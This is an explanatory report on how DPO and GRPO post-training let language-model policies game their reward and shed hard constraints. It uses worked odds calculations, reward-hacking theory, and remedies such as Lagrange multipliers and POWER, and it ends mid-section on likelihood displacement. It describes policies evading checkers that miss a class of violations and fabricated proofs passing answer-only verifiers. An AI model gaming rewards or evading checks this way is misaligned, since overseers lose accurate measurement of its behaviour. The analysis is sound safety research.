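# How direct preference optimisation and group relative policy optimisation produce policies that game their reward

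## Scalar rewards, hard constraints and the two training methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are two methods for adjusting a large language model's behaviour after pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In the later stage, called post-training, developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers, and then push it towards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. DPO, published in 2023, uses pairs of better and worse answers, while GRPO, published in 2024, uses answers that the model writes itself and an outside scorer marks.

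Much of what developers want from post-training is a matter of degree, such as clearer explanations or more correct proofs, but some requirements are absolute. A driving model must not leave the drivable area, however much time that would save, and an assistant with access to medical records must not disclose them to make an answer more complete. Standard DPO and GRPO do not handle such requirements separately. DPO has to teach them through the same ranking as everything else, and GRPO through the same score, and a model can score better after training yet break more rules. The right fix depends on whether the method, the data or the score is at fault.

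### Policy, reward and reference

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is a probability distribution that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, given a prompt x. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write this probability as a product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so training cannot make one response more likely without making others less likely. The function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities never returns exactly zero, so every forbidden response starts with a nonzero probability.

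A scalar reward r(x, y) is a single number assigned to a response y to a prompt x. It can come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses to the same prompt a human annotator will pick. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, the probability that the annotator prefers the first response is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. A gap of 1 between the scores corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 to 95%. The reward can also come from a verifier, a program or model that checks the response against something external, such as the known answer to a sum or a set of unit tests, and typically returns 1 or 0.

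The reference policy is the model as it stood before this stage of training, and training usually includes a charge for moving away from it. The charge uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: draw responses from the policy, take the logarithm of the policy's probability over the reference's probability for each, and average. The standard objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

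where the coefficient β sets the size of the charge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without the charge a policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. They call the charge a constraint, as much of the literature does. It is a penalty, though, and enough reward buys it off. It also has nothing to do with any particular rule about behaviour.

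### What DPO and GRPO do

DPO trains on a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. For each response, the training program computes the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability. It then changes the policy's weights so that the preferred response's ratio grows relative to the rejected one's. The program does this by minimising a logistic loss on the gap between the two log-ratios, multiplied by β. DPO uses no reward model, and the policy generates nothing during training. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

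GRPO takes in prompts and a scoring function, with no ready-made responses. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the method. The scorer gives each response a reward, and training raises the probability of responses that beat their group's average and lowers the probability of those that fall short. The group average replaces the critic, a second network of similar size that the older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains to predict rewards. The KL penalty goes directly into the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. (The abbreviation has a double use: Liu and colleagues also list a "GRPO" that is a variant of DPO, designed to protect the worst-off group of annotators.)

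GRPO is a policy-gradient method. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace this family of methods to one objective, the sum over all possible outputs of each output's probability times its reward. Differentiating this objective gives a training procedure: sample an output, compute the change of weights that would make it more likely, and multiply that change by the reward. Later methods keep this structure but replace the raw reward with something less noisy, such as its distance from an average. A policy trained this way can learn about a constraint only through that multiplier or the choice of samples. Shen and colleagues put DPO outside this family because it replaces the objective with one defined on preference data. In DPO, a constraint can affect training only through which responses the pairs contain and which response in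 each pair is labelled "preferred".

This difference affects what it means to say that the reward went up. Under GRPO, it means that the training reward rose, averaged over the responses the policy samples. The quantity that multiplies the update is centred on zero within every group, so its average can't rise. DPO has no training reward to report, so people who write about reward gains under DPO mean either the implicit reward or a score from outside the training. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, and the loss directly widens the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses. A wider gap on the training pairs is weak evidence about behaviour, because the trained policy may no longer write anything like either response. An outside score can come from a separate reward model or a judge. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, had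 GPT-4 compare summaries of forum posts with human-written ones, and DPO's summaries won about 61% of the comparisons, against 57% for PPO's.

### What makes a constraint hard

For a rule such as "never disclose a patient's name", an indicator cost C(x, y) is 1 if response y to prompt x breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Its average over prompts and responses is the violation rate. The same indicator can express three different requirements.

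The strictest constraint is a ban, which requires C to be 0 for every response the policy can produce. A ban shrinks the set of allowed policies without changing the reward.

A rate threshold is looser. It requires the average of C to stay at or below some level d, say 1%, while training maximises reward within that limit. The standard framework for this in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs to the usual states, actions and rewards, and sets a ceiling on the expected total of each cost. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses indicator costs so that each ceiling directly limits how often a behaviour occurs. In the paper's simplest test, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid on which a fifth of the tiles are lava, with a threshold of 0.01 for stepping onto lava. However, an average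 can hide consistent failures on rare requests. A policy that discloses names on every request of one type, and on no others, meets a 1% threshold if that type makes up 1% of traffic.

The third option is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a weight λ in advance and trains on r − λC. The designer sets no target violation rate, so the rate is whatever training produces. Girgis and colleagues describe hand-set weights that stay fixed throughout training as common practice in fine-tuning large models.

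### What a fixed penalty buys

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution if the policy can be any distribution. Rafailov and colleagues derive this solution, following earlier work, and build DPO on it.

Maximising the average of r minus β times the KL divergence is the same as minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Moving the second term inside the logarithm gives the average of log(π / (π_ref × exp(r/β))). The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one over responses, but dividing it by its own sum Z(x) makes it one. Call the result π*. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

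π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, training at its optimum takes the reference policy and multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales.

Now suppose that on some prompt every response that obeys the rule earns the same reward, and every response that breaks it earns g more, because breaking the rule makes the task easier, less a penalty p. Add up the probabilities on each side and divide one sum by the other. Z(x) cancels, and what remains is

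odds of violating after training = odds before × exp((g − p)/β)

Suppose the reference policy breaks the rule 1% of the time, the gain from breaking it is 1, and β is 0.1. A penalty of 0.5 leaves a net gain of 0.5, which multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(5), about 148, and raises the violation rate to 60%. A penalty of 1.5 divides the odds by the same factor, and the rate falls to about 0.007%, which is still roughly one response in 15,000.

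| Penalty (gain = 1) | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 99.6% | practically 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 60% | practically 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 0.007% | practically 0% |

With β at 1, the penalty for breaking the rule has little effect, and the policy stays close to its original behaviour. As β approaches zero, the violation rate goes to 100% if breaking the rule still raises the reward after the penalty, and to 0% if it lowers it. The rate stays the same only if the penalty exactly cancels the gain. In the row for a penalty of 0.9, the penalty cancels nine tenths of the gain, and the violation rate looks tolerable at β = 0.1. If someone then weakens the KL penalty to get more reward and changes nothing else, the policy will break the rule almost every time.

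No finite penalty rules out violations entirely, because an exponential is never zero and the reference policy gives every response some probability. The penalty needed to bring the violation rate down to a chosen level is the gain plus β times the logarithm of the ratio between the old odds and the target odds. In the example above, a penalty of only about 1.92 is enough to reduce the rate to one violation in a million. But to set the penalty this way, the designer has to know the gain, which differs from prompt to prompt and from response to response.

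Knowing the average gain doesn't help much either, because a penalty has to exceed the largest gain the policy can get from a violation. Suppose that 99 out of 100 rule-breaking responses gain nothing and one gains 1. A penalty of 0.5 is fifty times the average gain of 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the violation rate still rises from 1% to about 1.5%, because the exponential gives the most weight to the largest gains. More than 99% of violations are then of the profitable kind.

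These figures describe the optimum of an idealised objective, so they aren't forecasts of real training runs. Real runs stop early, and a network can't represent every distribution. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which changes the effective penalty for a violation, and DPO uses only the ranking. The formula does give the direction in which the objective pushes the policy and a sense of how abruptly that direction can reverse.

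### Adjusting the penalty during training

If nobody knows the right penalty in advance, the training program can search for it. This is the idea of a Lagrange multiplier. In place of r − λC with a fixed λ, one writes

L(π, λ) = average reward − λ × (violation rate − d)

and lets the policy push L up while λ, which may not go below zero, pushes it down. In practice the two take turns. After each batch of responses, the program measures the violation rate, subtracts the threshold, multiplies the difference by a step size, and adds the result to λ. Suppose the threshold is 1%, the step size is 1, and 30 responses in a batch of 1,000 break the rule. The rate is 3%, so λ goes up by 0.02. If a later batch has only 5 violations, λ comes down by 0.005, which leaves the policy freer to pursue reward.

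In the worked example, with β = 0.1 and a gain of 1, λ settles at 1 for a 1% threshold. At that penalty, violating the constraint and obeying it earn the same net reward, so the violation rate stays at the reference policy's 1%. A threshold of 0.1% would need λ ≈ 1.23. The designer specifies the violation rate, and solving the constrained program gives the penalty without anyone having to estimate the gain.

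Each constraint can have its own multiplier. Girgis and colleagues also rescale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the reward add up to one. A badly violated constraint can then determine nearly all of the update while the weights stay bounded.

The multiplier still has two limits. It enforces only an average, which can hide individual violations, and it responds only to violations that appear in a batch and that the indicator detects. With a threshold of zero, λ rises each time a batch contains a detected violation and never falls, which is as close as this approach gets to a ban. But a violation that occurs once in a million responses will be missing from nearly every batch of 1,000, and λ will not change on those batches. If the indicator misses a whole class of violations, the measured rate will be too low, and with a threshold above zero λ may even fall.

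### Reward hacking as a reversal of order

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of what this report has so far informally called "breaking the rule for reward". The paper distinguishes the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which training maximises. A pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if moving from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

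A hard constraint can make the proxy and the true reward rank two policies differently. Suppose the proxy gives one point for each solved problem, and the true reward also subtracts one point for each violation. Policy A solves 80% of problems and never breaks the rule. Policy B solves 85% and breaks it 30% of the time. B averages more than A on the proxy (0.85 to 0.80) but less on the true reward (0.55 to 0.80).

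The main theorem in the paper says that if the set contains all stochastic policies, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each outcome's probability times its reward, so the proxy and the true reward are both linear functions over the same space. Unless they increase in the same direction, or one is flat, some small shift of probability will raise one and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues show that restricting the set to policies that score near the top on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem. If the set is a finite list of policies, there is always a proxy that differs from the true reward and can't be hacked. A language model that samples its answers is stochastic, and training moves its probabilities continuously, so the theorem about all stochastic policies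 fits it better than the finite result.

The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but not that training will make that change. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They also concede that the definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It is symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which training on the proxy would seldom find and which would do little harm. In experiments by Pan and colleagues that they cite, optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

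A narrower version of the definition is more useful for judging an actual training run. One proof in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. If we replace the optimal policy with the one that training produced, we can check empirically whether the proxy reward went up while the true reward went down. If so, the policy games its reward. A rise in violations isn't enough by itself, because if the proxy score also fell, the training simply went badly.

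*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition to proxies that combine several rewards. Multi-reward hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the combined reward does worse on the true reward than some alternative. This condition is harder to meet than Skalse's, which requires only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. It also places the fault in the combination, since each reward may be reasonable on its own.

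### Three ways to lose a constraint

The odds formula suggests a way to sort the failures, according to what happened to the penalty.

If the score omits the constraint, p is zero, and the violation rate in the running example rises from 1% to 99.6%. Skalse and colleagues illustrate when an omission is harmless with a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Leaving the kitchen out of its instructions causes no reversal of order. But if the instructions mention only the attic, the robot will rank cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms, which reverses the correct order. As a rough rule, details are safe to leave out if together they matter less than any single detail that stays in. A hard constraint by definition outweighs everything else, so it is never safe to leave out.

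Omissions also occur in the training environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment leaves some limit implicit, so that a glitch or an oversight lets the policy bypass the task. The first kind requires rewriting the reward, while the second requires fixing the environment's bugs and enforcing its unstated limits. The boundary is fuzzy, as the paper acknowledges, because the reward and environment define the task together.

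Even when the score includes a constraint, the penalty for breaking it may be too small, as with the 0.5 penalty. This is hard to spot on paper because the constraint is visibly there. Whether the penalty is large enough depends on how much the policy can gain by breaking the constraint, and those gains only show up as the policy finds them.

The measurement can also be wrong, and here the kind of error matters more than its size. With a perfect checker, the penalty of 1.5 held violations to 0.007%. If the checker misses one violation in ten at random, the expected penalty drops to 1.35 and the violation rate rises to about 0.03%, which is still low. If instead it always misses one particular kind of violation, which makes up a tenth of the reference policy's violations, that kind carries no penalty, and about 96% of the optimal policy's responses are violations of that kind. The measured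 violation rate is then about 0.0003%, lower than with a perfect checker.

The measured violation rate can fall because the policy obeys the rule more often or because it breaks the rule in ways the checker misses. A training dashboard can't distinguish these cases, so telling them apart takes a second check that wasn't used in training.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single explanation for such failures, the proxy compression hypothesis. People judge a response on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but training needs one number. This reduction loses information, so responses that differ in ways people care about can receive the same score. For example, a verifier that checks only the last line gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated one that ends in the same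 answer.

Wang and colleagues name three forces that turn this loss into reward hacking. The first is the compression itself. The second is optimisation, which pushes the policy into regions where a high score is easy to get but the true value is low. The third is co-adaptation, in which the policy and its evaluator train on each other's output and can come to share blind spots instead of removing them. They argue that this account covers reward models trained on human choices, which fold many people's varied preferences into one score; AI judges, which pass on their own biases; and programmatic verifiers, which ignore how the answer was reached. They count DPO among the affected methods because it fits the same kind of preference data as a reward model.

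If a violating and an obeying response get the same score, the factor in the odds formula is exp(0), which is 1, so compression alone leaves the violation rate where the reference policy had it. For the rate to climb, breaking the rule has to earn reward in some other way, typically by making the task easier. The hypothesis includes this gain as its second force, but whether a given constraint holds depends on the size of the gain, which compression doesn't determine.

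The compression account remains a hypothesis, and it is so broad that it is not obvious what finding would count against it. The survey offers it as a way to organise existing findings. Li and colleagues, for example, attribute some failures to the way rewards are added together, but a defender of the hypothesis can correctly reply that adding two rewards is also a form of compression, which shows how widely the term can be applied. The survey goes further than the theory supports when it calls reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising through such a bottleneck, as opposed to an algorithmic error. Skalse and colleagues proved only that a reversal is possible. Girgis and colleagues trace one loss of constraint enforcement to the step where GRPO normalises a combined score, and report that doing the same arithmetic in a different order improves matters with the rewards unchanged.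 If that holds up, at least part of the problem is an algorithmic error.

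## What the DPO loss fixes and what it leaves open

DPO can learn a constraint only from its preference pairs, so what it learns depends on what information the training loss uses from each pair. The loss combines the KL-penalised optimum with the Bradley-Terry model of preferences.

### From the optimum to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the optimum backwards, for the reward. Taking logarithms of π* = π_ref × exp(r/β) / Z(x) and rearranging gives

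r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

This is no use for training as it stands, because Z(x) sums over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Write h(y) for the log-ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and σ for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If π is the optimal policy for the annotators' reward, then the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

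σ(β h(y₁) − β h(y₂))

The reward no longer appears. DPO puts the policy in training where the optimal policy stood, and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, that means minimising the average over all pairs of

−log σ(β h(y_w) − β h(y_l))

The quantity β h(y) is the implicit reward. It differs from the reward in the first equation by β log Z(x), which depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this term can be dropped without loss of generality, because two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

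Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each step then raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β × σ(−gap), where the gap is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. σ(−gap) starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly, and falls to about 0.05 when the gap reaches 3. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate. At β = 0.1, a gap of 3 means that the odds between the two responses have moved by a factor of exp(30), about ten trillion. If both responses are 300 tokens long, an average change of 0.05 in each token's log-probability is enough to produce this shift.

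With enough data, DPO solves the problem it was designed to solve. The minimum of its loss is the KL-penalised optimum for the annotators' reward if comparisons link every response the reference policy can produce and each comparison has many labels, but real datasets fall far short of these conditions.

### One gap per pair

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One pair in the data compares the first two. The third response breaks a rule and appears in no pair.

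| | Preferred | Rejected | Rule-breaking, in no pair | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy P | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.589 | 0.33 |
| Policy Q | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.589 | 1.79 |

P and Q both make the preferred response nine times as likely as the rejected one, so their losses are identical. P breaks the rule as often as the reference does, and Q breaks it nine times out of ten. The KL-penalised objective would penalise Q more than five times as much as P for moving away from the reference. The DPO loss has no such penalty, because β appears in it only as a multiplier on the gap.

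*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for DPO and related losses. Its smallest example also has three responses, but the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. If the reference gives those two responses equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss, whether it splits all its probability between them or puts nearly all of it on the third. The example needs the contradiction only so that the loss has a minimum. One label on one pair leaves the policy just as much freedom, as P and Q show.

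A neural network uses the same weights for every response, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of many responses that are in no pair. DPO wouldn't work without this generalisation. But which unseen responses become more likely and which become less likely depends on the network, the starting point and the optimiser, and the loss doesn't correct the result.

### A gap with no ceiling

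Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that 73% of annotators prefer should have a reward 1 higher than the alternative's. But a typical preference dataset has only one label per pair, so the observed frequency is 100%, and the best fit to 100% is an infinite reward gap. If no labels contradict one another, a flexible enough policy can satisfy all of them at once, and the loss keeps falling towards zero as the gaps grow. In the limit, the rejected response's probability relative to the preferred one's is zero, whatever the value of β. Training a separate reward model on the same labels also pushes the gaps towards infinity, but the scores it ends up with are finite, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves to increase them.

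Two methods related to DPO, SLiC and IPO, limit the gap. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which stops increasing the gap once it reaches 1. IPO uses a squared error, which also reduces the gap if it exceeds 1. Its designers proposed it because they thought DPO enforces its KL penalty poorly. Both methods set the same target whether annotators found a pair obvious or disagreed about it.

Reward-model distillation sets a separate target for each pair of responses. It first trains an ordinary reward model on the labels, then uses squared error to fit the policy so that its gap in implicit reward matches the reward model's gap. If the reward model rates one response 0.4 above the other, the policy's target gap is 0.4, and widening it further increases the loss. Fisch and colleagues proposed this in 2024 after finding that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity and often leave even the preferred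 responses with almost no probability, as summarised in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It also helps with coverage, because a reward model can score responses that no annotator has compared. However, it gives up DPO's main convenience, which is not needing a separate reward model, and if the reward model has learned nothing about a rule, the policy won't learn that rule from it.

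### Win rates that rise and then fall

A policy trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model is over-optimised when its reward score keeps rising while its actual quality declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a proxy reward model on data labelled by the gold model, then tracked the gold score as training raised the proxy score.

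In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether models trained with DPO-type losses, which have no proxy to exploit, decline in the same way. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. They trained with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each at seven values of β, for one pass through the data. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

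For DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference grew. With β set low, the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model went furthest from the reference and declined almost at once. IPO declined less than DPO and SLiC, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline, as expected if DPO's lack of a ceiling is part of the problem. But SLiC also has a ceiling, and it did about as badly as DPO.

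The curve from Gao and colleagues, d × (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, matched the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d matched them about as well as Gao's curve, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but little more about the curve's shape. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a sampling error of about three percentage points, so individual points are noisy. The rise and fall is harder to dismiss because it recurred across losses and model sizes, and in a smaller test on Google's Gemma 2 with a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

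Within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. Correcting for summary length didn't remove the decline in win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues blame responses that no training pair covers, which gain probability as training widens the gaps between paired responses. They demonstrated this in a toy setting where a small recurrent network makes three choices in a row, each from three options. They fine-tuned the network on three sequences, then trained it on a single preference pair with each of the three losses. All three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, often onto just a few of them, while both sequences in the pair tended to lose probability. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine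 where it goes. The paper doesn't report which texts gained probability in the summarisation runs, so the explanation is plausible for language models but demonstrated only in the toy setting.

Later work mostly points the same way. According to Yang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the implicit reward generalises significantly worse than a separate reward model when the data shift, and Shi and colleagues (2025) found that DPO favours behaviours that are statistically easy to tell apart over those that people value. The second finding matters for constraints because a breach can be a few words in a long answer.

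### Rare comparisons and the POWER method

Even responses that appear in the data may appear too rarely. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two kinds of reward hacking that arise when this happens by chance.

In what Rashidinejad and Tian call Type I reward hacking, a poor response wins a rare comparison by chance. Suppose a good response appears in most of the comparisons, and a bad one, worth one unit of reward less, is compared with it only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the bad response has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, no other data contradicts the label, and DPO raises the bad response above the good one. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1 in which DPO, at any β, earns over 0.15 less reward than the best available policy with at least 10% probability. IPO fails in the same case.

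In Type II, a good response loses a rare comparison by chance, and training makes a good initial policy worse. The construction starts from the best policy available, and DPO makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. Both results hold even though the policy stays close to the reference, so a small KL divergence doesn't rule out reward hacking.

Both could happen to a constraint. An annotator might overlook a disclosed name in an otherwise excellent answer, and that answer could win its only comparison. Or the reference policy might already refuse a dangerous request, but the only refusal in the data loses to a reply that sounds more helpful. More labels would fix either problem, as long as annotators notice the breach most of the time. If they consistently miss it or don't mind it, more labels will only make the policy more confident.

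Their remedy for Type I, POWER, selects the policy that does best under the least favourable reward still compatible with the pairs. Under such a reward, one lucky win isn't enough reason to favour a response. POWER also replaces the KL penalty with weighted entropy, a bonus for spreading probability over many responses, with weights the designer can set for each response. In the version they recommend, this reduces to a DPO-like loss on the average log-probability per token, plus a term that raises the probability of preferred responses. The extra term favours the response that wins often, and in the Type I example it provably recovers the best policy.

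POWER doesn't help when a good response is rare, and on its own it fails the paper's Type II example by more than 0.2. The paper therefore adds dynamic labels, which start at full strength and move during training towards the value at which their pair would no longer change the policy. The label for a rare comparison reaches that value before the policy has changed much, while the policy learns from a frequent comparison before its label gets there. The proof assumes that the same comparison recurs, so that it can be called rare or frequent. Nearly every comparison in a language dataset is unique, so how well the distinction carries over has to be tested empirically.

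On Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, POWER with dynamic labels beat DPO in all four setups. The biggest gain was on a small dataset of about 7,000 pairs written by other models, where the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 18.5% to 31.5%. POWER without dynamic labels reached 29.6%, so most of the gain came from the changed objective. These tests measure how good answers look to a judge, not how often the models broke any particular rule.

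### Is DPO equivalent to training on a reward?

The standard argument for DPO is that it reaches the same policy as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to the preference pairs and then maximises the KL-penalised reward. Yang and colleagues argue that this holds only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one, an assumption they say had gone unnoticed.

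The RLHF optimum need not make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. It multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by exp(reward gap / β). Suppose the reference makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, the reward gap is 0.2 and β is 0.1. The multiplier is exp(2), about 7.4, so the rejected response is still 135 times as likely. Under the RLHF objective, this is the best balance between reward and staying close to the reference. In their counterexample, Yang and colleagues start from this optimum and shift a little probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, which lowers the DPO loss. The RLHF optimum therefore isn't the minimum of the DPO loss, and the two methods have different objectives.

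The step is correct, but it doesn't depend on the lopsided reference. With a reference at even odds, the RLHF optimum makes the preferred response 7.4 times as likely as the other, and the assumption holds. The same small shift still lowers the DPO loss, because the loss on a pair with only one label always falls as the implicit reward gap widens. If the data instead contain the pair many times, with labels split 55 to 45, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 0.2, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is also 0.2. This is the RLHF optimum whether the reference starts at even odds or at 1,000 to 1.

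Whether the methods agree depends on whether the labels occur in their true proportions. Yang and colleagues assume those proportions when they argue that the methods agree, but use one-way labels when they argue that the methods differ. They concede in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds regardless of their theorem's assumption, and that DPO's own optimum pushes the odds to infinity. They are right that the equivalence is conditional, but their theorem seems to state the wrong condition, and the more familiar problem of the unbounded gap explains the counterexample better.

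Their measurements on real data also need careful interpretation. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a widely used preference dataset, the assumption fails for 45.5% of pairs. The reference model's log-odds between the two responses have a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward gap divided by β averages 0.2. At β = 0.1, the mean reward gap is therefore 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that annotators split 50.5 to 49.5. The scores are more likely to be on some other scale. But if the log-odds are roughly normally distributed, multiplying every reward gap by fifty would still leave the assumption false for more than a third of pairs.

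But a spread that large mostly reflects length and wording, not preferences, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A policy can answer carefully nearly every time and still give any one careful answer a lower probability than a curt, careless one, because there are many more ways to write the careful answer. So if the assumption fails on a pair, that is weak evidence that the policy behaves badly.

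The practical problem behind the argument is still real. If the reference's log-odds are −47, then by the time training has raised them to zero, the σ part of the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.01. The loss on such a pair is then very low even though the rejected response is still as likely as the preferred one, and further progress is slow. Yang and colleagues tested this by first fine-tuning the reference on rejected responses, taken from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO then scored 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2. Their own method, constrained preference optimisation, which requires a larger gap before the loss flattens out, scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%, down from 34.0% with the intact reference. The experiment supports the claim that DPO performs poorly from a bad starting point, which is a weaker claim than the theorem.

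### A rule that no pair illustrates

If no pair in the data contrasts a response that follows a rule with one that breaks it, the DPO loss has no term that rewards following the rule. Pairs in which both responses follow the rule, or both break it to the same degree, don't help. Policies with violation rates of 10% and 90% can therefore have exactly the same loss, as P and Q do, and more training on the same pairs won't favour the safer one.

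RLHF has a milder version of this problem. Its reward model has learned nothing about the rule either, but if it happens to score compliant and rule-breaking responses equally, the KL-penalised optimum keeps the reference policy's odds between them. DPO has this property only when the data cover the rule-breaking responses. Here they do not, so the policy's behaviour on those responses depends on how the network generalises. Training on pairs about disclosing names may also teach the model to withhold addresses, but if the preferred responses are more forthcoming in general, the policy may learn to be forthcoming with everything.

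Raising β is a weak safeguard. A higher β did keep policies closer to the reference in the summarisation experiments, but KL divergence averages over all behaviour, and rule violations may add little to it. A policy can go from breaking a rule 1% of the time to 10% of the time with a divergence of only 0.14, less than half the divergence that the harmless policy P incurred by improving on its one pair.

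## How DPO can make a forbidden response more likely

DPO's loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. The probability they lose has to go to other responses, and some of those may be ones the developers wanted to suppress. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the drop in the preferred response's probability. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example opposite in meaning.

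### One prompt, one token

The effect is easiest to derive when each response is a single token. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and every token z in the vocabulary has an output vector W_z. A token's score is the dot product W_z · h, and its probability is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. That sum is the same for the preferred token w and the rejected token l, so it cancels from the gap between them:

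log π(w) − log π(l) = (W_w − W_l) · h

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through this gap. The change in h that lowers the loss fastest is therefore a step along the difference d = W_w − W_l. A small step of size η adds η × (W_z · d) to the score of every token z, including tokens in no pair. Since the probabilities must still add up to one, the log-probability of z changes by

η × (W_z · d − the average of W_v · d over all tokens v)

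where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token gains if its output vector is better aligned with d than the average. The preferred token is always better aligned with d than the rejected one, so the gap widens, but it can still be below the average. A third token can be better aligned with d than either of them.

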